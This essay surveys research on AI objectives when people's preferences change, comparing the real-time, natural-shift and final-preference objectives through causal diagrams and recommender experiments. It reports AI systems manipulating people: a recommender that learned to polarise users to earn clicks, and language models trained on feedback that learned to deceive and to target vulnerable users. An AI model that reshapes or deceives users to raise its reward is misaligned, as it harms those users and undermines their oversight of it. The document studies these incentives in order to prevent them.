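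The agent that did better learned from a counterfactual answer, the one that a fixed default policy (here, walking straight to the mother) would have obtained, rather than from the answer it actually obtained. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but also less flexible. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle the details in advance, including what counts as asking.

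### Tracing the influence in a diagram

The problem for both the chess agent and the robot is that their actions affect something that in turn affects their score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general test using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of arrows without loops. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision D, one or more nodes for its utility U, and nodes for other facts. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, and an arrow into D means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses.

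Take a recommender that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect the clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. To find out whether the recommender gains through the opinions, one changes them while holding the posts fixed. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d for which

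E_π*[ U_{X_d} | o ] ≠ E_π*[ U | o ],

where o is what the agent has observed. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed from the decision actually made.

Suppose a political post makes the user angry and an apolitical one leaves her calm. Angry users click on political posts 80% of the time, calm users would click on them 50% of the time, and everyone clicks on apolitical posts 40% of the time. The recommender's best policy is to show political posts, which users then click on 80% of the time. If it showed the same post but the user stayed as calm as an apolitical post would have left her, the click rate would be 50%. Because the two rates differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood. If calm users also clicked on political posts 80% of the time, the incentive would vanish, although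 the recommender would still make people angry.

In the original version of this example, the recommender would show political posts even if they had no effect on mood, because 0.5 is still higher than 0.4. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the agent's effect on X changes its score, not that the agent chose its action for the sake of that effect.

The definition replaced an older test of whether an agent would gain from setting X at will. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the older test included things an agent can't feasibly achieve. For example, a recommender might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they arrived with.

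The diagram is useful because it often gives an answer without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from D through X to U. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out. A diagram also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it is only as reliable as the modeller's knowledge of the causes.

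*Agent Incentives* suggests repairing the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path would then lead from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the incentive would disappear. The posts would still change her opinions, and the two definitions of an incentive classify such effects differently.

### Side effects and the random agent

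The earlier agent, whose objective rewards only random behaviour, can earn points for randomness in a single run if it sees a coin flip before each step and gets 1 point for obeying the coin. On heads it must show Bob a conspiracy theory, and on tails it must do nothing.

The only optimal policy obeys every coin flip, so after one step Bob is a conspiracy theorist with probability one half, compared with zero under inaction. This is an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition for a DR-MDP. In the diagram, arrows run from the coin and the action to the points, and from the action to Bob, but not from Bob to the points. The agent would still earn its point for obeying if Bob had the preferences that inaction would have left him with, so there is no instrumental control incentive on his preferences.

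The DR-MDP definition covers side effects that the diagram leaves out, but it can omit an incentive to keep preferences as they are, which the diagram includes. Suppose a system pursues the real-time objective with Bob for only two steps, starting from his natural state. Doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20, and showing him conspiracy theories twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. The best policy is inaction, so there is no influence incentive under the DR-MDP definition. Yet if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the second step, inaction would earn 10 − 100 = −90. His preferences affect the score and the system could change them, so there is an instrumental control incentive in the diagram. The system gains from keeping Bob as he is, and here doing nothing is enough. If a friend were sending him conspiracy theories, the same objective might reward the system for interfering.

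Each definition suits a different worry. Better optimisation tends to strengthen an influence that helps the agent achieve its objective, but there is no such pressure on a side effect. This is a good reason to single out instrumental control. However, an agent that acts at random can still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and removing only the instrumental incentive would not change that agent.

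### Alice's assistant in each model

| Model | What the agent's actions can change | What the model can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | The agent's own utility function | A person whose preferences change |
| Online reward learning | The agent's estimate of the right reward function | Whether a new estimate reflects better evidence or a changed person |
| Causal influence diagram | Any variable the modeller draws after the decision | How strong an incentive is |
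| DR-MDP | The person's preference state | An agent that rewrites its own objective |

The dinner assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health would pass the self-modification test, because its utility function is her satisfaction throughout. It doesn't need to rewrite that goal, since it can satisfy it by changing her.

If the assistant is treated as a reward learner, its learning process is riggable, because it steers the feedback it learns from. The same is true of a tutor who gets a child to like algebra and then caters to that liking. Requiring the learning process to be uninfluenceable would rule out both, unless the designers had already specified in the candidate reward functions how to value a person before and after such a change.

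A diagram would show the path from reassurance through Alice's worry to her ratings, so people could see the problem before measuring anything. But whoever draws it has to decide what goes into the utility node. If the node contains only her rating on the evening of each dinner, the diagram leaves out the earlier Alice's opinion of those dinners, which a DR-MDP includes.

The model most similar to the DR-MDP is the one in the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues. Its reward function can also change from step to step, partly through the agent's own actions. But the model includes a second, fixed function, the intended one, which defines what the agent should do throughout. Including a fixed function makes sense when the changeable one is a computer program whose designers know what they meant by it. To apply the model to Alice, someone would first have to say which of her preference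 states supplies the intended function.

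## What does an agent do if it maximises satisfaction as felt at each moment?

The real-time objective scores each step with the reward function that the person has at that step:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The case for this objective is that Monday's Alice eats Monday's dinner, so she should judge it. Her earlier and later selves are worse placed to do so, because Sunday's Alice won't taste it and next year's Alice will have forgotten it. An assistant with this objective adapts when she tires of salad and doesn't hold her to resolutions she has dropped. The data are also easy to collect, since developers only have to ask her at the time.

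If the agent's actions had no effect on Alice's preference states, the objective would be hard to fault, because the agent could raise its total only by serving her better. When its actions do affect them, it can also raise the total by changing her preference state. The dinner assistant that soothed Alice's worries was pursuing this objective, and both its 219 points and the 150 they were compared with were real-time scores.

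### Bob's objection counts once

Bob again starts in his natural state. If the system does nothing for H steps, natural Bob gives each step 10, for a total of 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he gives the first step −100 because he is still in his natural state. Influenced Bob then gives each of the remaining H − 1 steps 100, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Steps (H) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
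|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob produces less total satisfaction than leaving him alone over two steps, but more over three or more. The system gains nothing by waiting to influence him. It also doesn't gain by stopping once he is influenced, because he then gives −100 to any step without conspiracy theories.

Natural Bob would score a three-step run of exposures at −300, but the real-time objective uses his scores only while he is in his natural state, so it counts only −100 of that. His objection lowers the total once, and the system benefits at every later step from having removed it.

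A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the result. If he rated an exposure at −1,000, constant exposure would overtake inaction at step 13. As long as influenced Bob gives more reward per step than natural Bob does, converting him yields more total reward than inaction over a long enough run. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for a wider class of DR-MDPs.

### Making people easier to please

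In the long run, the agent's total reward depends on how much it can obtain from the person in each preference state. The objective therefore favours states in which people are easy to satisfy, whether or not they wanted to be in them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the video game Overcooked in which a robot and a human player cook soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and a finished soup earns 25 points. The player also enjoys the work itself, which gives her θ points for every onion she delivers and 1 − θ for every plate, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Doing a task makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

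A player who cares only about plates gets 1 point of enjoyment per soup, while one who cares only about onions gets 3. A robot with the real-time objective can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. After she has carried three onions, her θ has risen from 0 to 0.875, and she now likes carrying onions, the job that comes up more often in the kitchen.

People adapt in this way without a robot, and learning to enjoy the work at hand is often good. The blocking is harder to defend. A full conversion adds only 2 points per soup, so if the blocking makes the pair miss a single soup, they need about thirteen more to make up the loss. The robot would therefore block only in a long game.

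### A change that both selves oppose

Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree, so any policy will disappoint one of them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the two preference states agree, but an agent that maximises the real-time objective goes against both.

| Action | Score in the original state | Score in the shifted state | Next preference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 | original |
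| Influence | 0 | 20 | shifted |

The person prefers inaction by 5 points in either state. This DR-MDP has no normative ambiguity, since doing nothing at every step is the best policy by both sets of scores. But influencing her lowers the score by 5 points now and raises it by 20 at the next step, because she will then be in the state with the higher scores. The agent therefore influences her at every step except the last, when there is no next step to gain from.

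Over three steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 on this objective and the agent's plan scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The original self gives the plan 5 and inaction 15, while the shifted self gives them 65 and 75. Both selves therefore rate the plan 10 points below inaction, although it scores 30 points higher on the objective.

The extra points come entirely from switching between the two columns. The shifted self gives 25 points to a step of inaction whatever state she is in, so she doesn't think the shift improved her life. She just scores more generously than she did before it.

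Subtracting 20 from both of the shifted self's scores changes none of her choices, and she still prefers inaction by 5 points. But the two columns are now identical, so the agent leaves her alone. The agent's behaviour depended on a constant that has no bearing on what she prefers in either state.

This is a practical problem when developers learn a separate reward function for each preference state from people's comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards, so adding 20 to both doesn't change it. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence about how high one state's rewards should be relative to another's. The software would set those levels arbitrarily, and they would determine whether the agent has a reason to change people's preferences.

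Carroll and colleagues consider whether the agent should move the person to the higher-scoring state anyway. They answer that her reward functions should already reflect her view of such a move, and that when her two selves agree, the agent should respect their judgement. This seems right if the scores come from careful questions about the influence itself. It's less convincing if they come from quick ratings, which may not reflect any view about being changed.

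### Recommenders that earn reward from clicks

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to the real-time objective, because their reward is total clicks or other engagement, and each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. This holds whether developers train them on records of past behaviour or on simulated users fitted to those records.

The match is imperfect, because a click is only a rough sign of satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues also note that most deployed recommenders choose each item for immediate engagement, without planning ahead. But there is pressure to plan further. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) warns that focusing on short-term clicks and watch time often lowers users' long-term satisfaction, and describes models that add up discounted reward over time. In Bob's case, adding up reward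 over a longer period makes conversion worthwhile.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) takes this approach. It compares recommendation policies by their cumulative reward over ten turns with a simulated user, whose predicted interest in an item depends on her history. A policy could score well by finding items she already likes or by changing what she likes, and the total reward alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

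### A recommender that learned to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a learning algorithm would find a policy of the second kind. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system could get more reward by changing the user's preferences. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

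The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 point per click, with a slight discount for later clicks. The average reward from a post is therefore the user's current probability of clicking on it, so the recommender's objective is almost exactly a real-time one.

The five users are a strong left-winger, a moderate left-winger, a centrist and two right-wingers. The strong left-winger starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each other kind. The centrist starts at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each other kind. The recommender observes only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on, not the probabilities themselves.

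Kasirzadeh and Evans also let posts change users' preferences. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the model multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 75%. Left-wing posts have the corresponding effect on right-wing users. They based this on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

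This might increase the total number of clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left-winger if her tastes stayed fixed. Suppose instead that seven right-wing posts are enough to bring her to the ceiling. They get an average of 0.7 clicks between them, and the 23 left-wing posts that follow get 17.25, for a total of almost 18.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of an episode showing left-wing and centrist posts, apparently to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. For the rest of the episode it showed them mainly left-wing posts, and by then they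 had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

The centrist serves as a check because the simulation contains no way to polarise her. The recommender mostly showed her the centrist posts that she liked from the start, so it showed unpopular posts only to people whom those posts would change. The three phases also appeared with four users who weren't part of its training, and the phases reappeared each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system.

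It is less clear how much the recommender gained by this. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of an episode and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The crude rule earned similar rewards, which adds to their concern because training settled on polarisation even though another policy did about as well. But the rule's ten random recommendations include three or four from the opposing side on average, so it also polarises people and earns reward from it. A better comparison would be the one in their own definition, with a recommender trained on users whose tastes stay fixed, but they infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations instead.

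They chose the simple, tabular form of Q-learning over the deep neural networks common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy. That proof assumes that the agent's view of the situation includes everything relevant to what happens next. Six running totals don't quite meet this condition, because they leave out the order of the clicks.

The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm can discover a way to increase its reward by changing people, without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show how often real recommenders have such an opportunity, because the designers built this one into the experiment.

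### Later tests

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports a similar test on language models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The polarising recommender was similarly selective, and a developer who checked a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. However, a model can win approval by deceiving people without changing what they want, so this is stronger evidence that models will game feedback than that they will reshape preferences.

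Some developers already train on reactions from real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in a live product. They reported an improvement with real users, but also pressure towards reward hacking, where the system scores well in ways its developers didn't intend. One would expect that pressure from this kind of objective, but it could have many causes besides a change in preferences.

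The users in the polarisation experiment are passive, but real people sometimes notice how a feed affects them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who click less over time to protect their original opinions. Their opinions return to where they started, while those of users who keep clicking at a fixed rate drift furthest. But the platform in these experiments follows a fixed policy. A recommender that kept learning might learn to influence users despite their caution, or might learn that influencing them no longer increased its reward.

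More realistic simulated users would help, but building them is difficult. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users who periodically reflect on what they have seen and update their profiles. Such a design relies on the language model's predictions of how people change instead of evidence. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsyBer-Agent* that current simulators based on language models generally produce realistic short-term responses but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. A test of the real-time objective needs to simulate shifting preferences accurately.

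### What if the numbers are right?

A defender of the real-time objective can argue that the conspiracy example is unfair. If influenced Bob really gets 100 from each step, he is far better off than natural Bob, who gets 10, and we should be glad for him even if we dislike his opinions. If he isn't better off, the fault lies in how his satisfaction was measured.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence relies on both disputed assumptions, that well-being is a sum over time and that different selves score on the same scale. They accept the first for the sake of argument but mainly doubt the second. Even if such comparisons make sense in principle, developers would need to measure the scores accurately enough to rely on them, and each self would have a reason to exaggerate his score if he knew how it would be used.

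If the numbers are meant to be evaluations, meaning how strongly a person approves or disapproves of what the agent does, then the case where both selves oppose the influence is a serious problem for the defence.

If the numbers instead measure how good each moment feels, the defence is stronger. The same table could then describe someone who would enjoy everything more after a change she doesn't want, such as a person with depression who refuses a treatment that would work. Some people would say that the agent should make the change anyway, and others that it shouldn't, because she refused. Better measurement wouldn't end this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

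Users' clicks on a recommender's suggestions don't clearly measure either of these things. Clicks are easy to add up and compare, since each counts as 1 whoever makes it. But a user who clicks twice as often as she did last year may be happier, angrier or more bored.

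## Can the preferences a person would have had without the AI serve as the standard?

The initial-preference objective, which judges every step by the preferences Alice had at the start, holds her to tastes that she might have outgrown on her own. The natural-shift objective allows for this growth. It judges each step by the preferences she would have had at that time if the agent had done nothing:

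U_NS(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Suppose Alice would have a 70% chance of loving spicy food by next March if the agent did nothing. A curry in March then earns 0.7 times the score she would give it if she loved spicy food, plus 0.3 times the score she would give it if she didn't. These weights come from the inaction policy, so the agent can't raise its total by changing her preferences.

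The two objectives lead to different behavior if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Without the system, he would return to his natural state after one step. Under the initial-preference objective, the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, because Bob at step 0 wants to see them forever. Under the natural-shift objective, it shows them only at step 0, because from step 1 onward the objective uses the preferences Bob would have had without the system. That one exposure still keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist for one extra step before he returns to his natural state.

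### Estimating preferences from clicks

To apply this objective, developers have to know how a person would have changed without the AI, but they can't observe even her actual preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for recommenders. They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x, with the product u·x as the item's value to her. At each step the recommender shows a list and the user picks one item, with a probability that grows exponentially with the item's value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

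A neural network takes the lists and clicks so far as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula converts that distribution into a prediction of her next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the clicks people made. Training requires no labeled preferences, because the network learns to infer those that best explain the clicks.

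The same network can forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The new recommender shows a list to a simulated user, and the network generates the user's click. The network adds the list and the click to the history it uses to predict the next step. The forecast is the average of many such runs.

The method depends on the choice formula, and different preferences can in principle explain the same clicks. When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong formula, the estimates were about as good as with the right one. A worse formula also predicted clicks less well, and developers could check those predictions against real users' clicks.

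### Penalising departures from a baseline

The researchers then define "safe shifts" as changes in preference that designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change, which they call very crude. The other is how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. Their ideal is a user who can see and process all the available content and so has full control over how her tastes develop. No such user exists, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's choices.

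To measure a departure, they take the items x_t that the user picked and compare their value under her actual preferences with their value under the safe ones:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ].

This is a measure of disagreement about what she consumed, so a change in her opinion of items she never picks costs nothing. In the experiments, the penalised recommender maximises the sum of

x_t · u_t + x_t · u_0 + x_t · u_t^rnd,

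where u_0 stands for her initial preferences and u_t^rnd for those she would have had under the random recommender. The three terms correspond to the real-time, initial-preference and natural-shift objectives. The researchers describe the mixture as hedging their bets about the value of a change in preferences.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences are near two other directions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The training data came from 10,000 ten-step runs under a mixture of earlier recommenders, with a quarter of the runs held back for checking.

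The experiment compared myopic recommenders, which consider only the next choice, with long-horizon ones trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 runs, and small differences in the sums come from rounding.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
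| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it drove users into one small region of the circle, where they picked things they would initially have found worthless. The myopic recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind. The random feed also moved users, but in the opposite direction.

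The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the researchers mention. However, the penalised recommender had only about 8% less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one, which is closer to most deployed recommenders.

The last column is weak evidence of success, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. The stronger evidence is that users' preferences visibly stayed closer to their initial and natural courses.

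These figures also depend on access to the true rules by which the simulated users change. When the researchers trained and judged the long-horizon recommenders with the learned model instead, the penalised one still scored higher, at 15.15 against 7.17. But the unpenalised recommender's true score was 3.36, so the model's estimate for the more manipulative system was over twice the true figure. A developer who used the model to decide whether a system was safe enough to release, rather than just to rank systems, could be badly misled. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded.

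### Removing the route through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to reach a similar standard. They call part of a situation "delicate" if, like a user's preferences, it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. An agent's action can affect its reward by several routes, and their path-specific objective excludes any effect that runs through the delicate part.

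To score an action a, designers first delete the arrows that lead from the action into the delicate state z, whether directly or through the rest of the situation. They then give z the values it would have had under a default action ā and calculate the utility that would follow if the agent did a while z took those values. No path then leads from the action through z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the person's preferences.

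In one small example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as though he will stay where he is, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

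The agent can adapt in this way because it starts its comparison from the current situation at each decision. But if a recommender that works this way accidentally polarises a user, her polarised tastes become the starting point for its next comparison. The natural-shift objective avoids this by comparing everything with a history that starts at step 0.

The path-specific objective changes who chooses the items as well as who evaluates them. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study, the influenced user picks the items and her natural self evaluates them. A path-specific recommender is instead rewarded for the clicks that her natural self would have made, so an influenced user's extra clicks don't increase its reward.

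### Harm without an incentive

An agent without such an incentive may still change someone's preferences, so Farquhar and colleagues add a condition called stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which survives use as a mallet but comes apart under the right pressure. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. A single bad outcome can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

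Their simulated recommender failed this condition. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Those who click also become more active. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours recommenders that have made their user base predictable.

Path-specific scoring slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like those topics more, whatever the recommender's objective. Even random recommendations caused some drift. One version of the test used random recommendations as the default policy, so the "natural" preferences there already included some effect of the feed.

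Another obstacle is that, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Designers would have to observe how events unfold after the new action while the person's preferences develop as they would have after the default action, and no real user is ever in both conditions. A simulator can combine the two, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

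### When the natural self is a poor judge

Even if we knew someone's natural preferences perfectly, they would not be a good guide. In the Writer's Curse, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. Without the AI's influence he would still want to be a poet, so the natural-shift objective rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry and does not count his later misery.

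The natural-shift objective fails in the clickbait example for a different reason. A reader who trusts her news feed prefers clickbait to ordinary news, but exposure to clickbait leaves her disillusioned. If the feed showed only ordinary news, she would keep her trust, so the objective evaluates every step by the preferences she would have if she still trusted the feed and had never experienced clickbait. Under those preferences, the best policy is to show her clickbait at every step.

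The natural-shift objective also gives no credit for improving on the preferences a person would have had without the AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a child rates an algebra lesson at −1 and a game at 2, and would do so for years without a tutor. After ten lessons she would rate each further lesson at 6. The objective still scores those later lessons at −1 each, because that is how she would have rated them without the tutor. It would permit the teaching only if she already valued it without having been tutored.

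The averaging in the formula causes a further problem, even when the agent influences nobody. Suppose again that Bob, if left alone, would come to like jazz or folk with equal probability. Jazz Bob rates jazz at 10, folk Bob rates folk at 8, and each rates the other music at 0. The weighted scores are 5 for jazz and 4 for folk, so the agent plays jazz even to a Bob who has come to love folk by himself. The definition by Farquhar and colleagues avoids this in principle, because it holds chance events fixed to determine what this particular person would have become.

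### Forbidding any departure

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, the constrained real-time objective. It keeps the real-time objective but allows only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would under inaction:

maximise E_π[ Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

This agent plays folk to Bob if he prefers folk and jazz if he prefers jazz, provided that the music doesn't change his tastes. It also leaves Derek alone and doesn't show the reader the clickbait.

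An AI under this constraint may be able to do very little. Every exposure to conspiracy theories changes natural Bob's next preference state, so the constraint permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies for five of their examples, and under this objective the optimal policy is inaction in all five, if ordinary news counts as inaction. A real assistant could do even less, because almost any dinner slightly affects what Alice wants next, and the constraint rules out even small effects. Caps on influence like those of Kanwal and Tran would allow some small effects, but someone would have to decide how much influence is too much.

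The constraint also treats every influence except the agent's as natural. If a friend's messages would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the agent must let that happen, even if natural Bob asked for its help.

The constraint also still allows some manipulation, because it restricts only the probabilities of preference histories. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Bob's town gets a jazz club or a folk club, and that without the agent he would be equally likely to love jazz or folk, independently of the flip. An agent that makes him love whichever music the club plays satisfies the constraint, even though it produces his taste in every case, because each taste still has a probability of one half. It also achieves more satisfaction than an agent that leaves him alone, because his taste always matches the club.

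### What would "without the AI" mean?

Both objectives depend on the choice of baseline. Researchers who study how much social media platforms amplify certain content also disagree about which baseline to use. According to Carroll and colleagues, perhaps the most common is a feed in reverse chronological order, but some researchers have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

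A reader's natural preferences, those she would have had without the AI, can depend on what replaces it. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. A random feed reflects what people upload, and they may have made that content so that an earlier recommender would promote it. If she left the platform, her tastes would depend on what she did instead, such as watching television.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study proposes a way to "turn back time" for a user whom earlier systems have already affected. One network estimates her initial preferences from her later clicks, and another simulates how they would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning. This could work for someone who joined a service as an adult and whose full history is on record. It is harder to apply to someone who has used an assistant since childhood, because she may have no earlier adult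 tastes to recover. If everyone in the data uses an assistant, predicting preferences without one also requires extrapolating far beyond that data, and the researchers warn that such predictions can be less accurate.

The standard also depends on whether we imagine removing one person's AI or everyone's. If only Alice loses her dinner assistant, her friends still recommend places that their assistants found, and the local restaurants still cook for customers whose assistants place the orders, so her "natural" tastes would partly be a product of other people's assistants. If everyone loses theirs, the comparison is with a town without assistants, for which there are no data. Comparing Alice with and without her own assistant is more practical, and it seems right for judging what that one program does to her. But if every assistant steers its user towards the same few restaurants, Alice might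 have ended up there anyway by following her friends. Each assistant could then appear almost harmless, even though together they had changed what the whole town likes to eat.

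## Should the person's later verdict decide whether the agent did well?

The natural-shift objective takes no account of what people learn by living with the results. It ignores Derek's misery as a poet, and it can't credit a tutor with a child's new love of algebra. Asking the person afterwards would deal with both problems. The final-preference objective does this by judging every step by the preferences she has when the run is over:

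U_FP(ξ) = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Here θ_H is her preference state after the last action.

The case for this objective is that people usually judge a choice better once they know how it turned out. Someone who has lived abroad for five years knows what they could partly only guess at before moving. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time. If Derek has spent years writing poems he hates, he would give the push into poetry a bad score. The child who has come to enjoy algebra might give a good score even to the early lessons she disliked.

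### One step is enough

In the conspiracy example, the real-time objective favoured converting Bob only in runs of three steps or more, because natural Bob's objection still counted once. Under the final-preference objective, it doesn't count at all. In a one-step run, if the system does nothing, Bob ends in his natural state and rates the run 10. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends as a conspiracy theorist and rates the run 100. Influence is therefore optimal even at H = 1. Natural Bob could rate the exposure at minus a million without changing the result, because the objective counts only the rating Bob gives after he has become a conspiracy theorist.

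The objective can also affect when the agent influences the person. In the earlier example where both selves oppose the influence, the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the shifted self scores them 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction throughout scores 15. The best plan under the final-preference objective is to do nothing twice and then influence the person at the last step. The shifted self then judges all three steps, so the plan scores 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, even though both selves rate it 5 points below inaction. A developer who watched only the first two steps would see nothing wrong, because the agent does nothing until the third.

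Someone also has to decide when the run ends, and that choice can reverse the verdict. After three exposures, Bob scores the run 300. If the system then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his natural state and scores the same three exposures −300. Waiting before asking for a verdict therefore helps guard against influence that wears off, but not against influence that lasts. An agent that is still running during the wait has an incentive to make its influence last.

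### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often apply the same standard to themselves. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should. This seemingly good reasoning obviously fails in some cases. A drug might make her happy with choices that seriously harm her, or misleading evidence might convince her that a pointless expedition had been worth the trouble. Harman sets such cases aside and asks about later preferences that are reasonable and well informed.

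The reasoning seems to rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if they reasonably believe that they will later have a reasonable preference for it and won't be a worse judge by then.

Harman argues that this is false. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can predict that she would love the child and be glad to have had him. That later preference would be reasonable and wouldn't involve any mistake, but she should still wait. What would make it reasonable is her love for a particular child, and she doesn't have that love yet. (Harman's other main example concerns parents who decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. To count against the principle, it needs only the claim that they aren't required to prefer leaving the baby deaf. Harman also holds the stronger view that they should prefer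 the implant, which she acknowledges is controversial.)

A similar principle might hold for beliefs. They always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so a better-informed future self can serve as an expert. But what it is reasonable for a person to prefer can change with her character and with the people she loves.

If the teenager waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so her later gladness can't decide between the options. Harman also has a counterexample to the rule that she should choose whichever option would make her more glad, which is roughly how the final-preference objective would choose for her. A mother of four has a fulfilling career and only just makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, whereas if she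 didn't, she would feel only a milder gladness at having been prudent. Under this rule she should have the fifth child, even though that is the worse choice.

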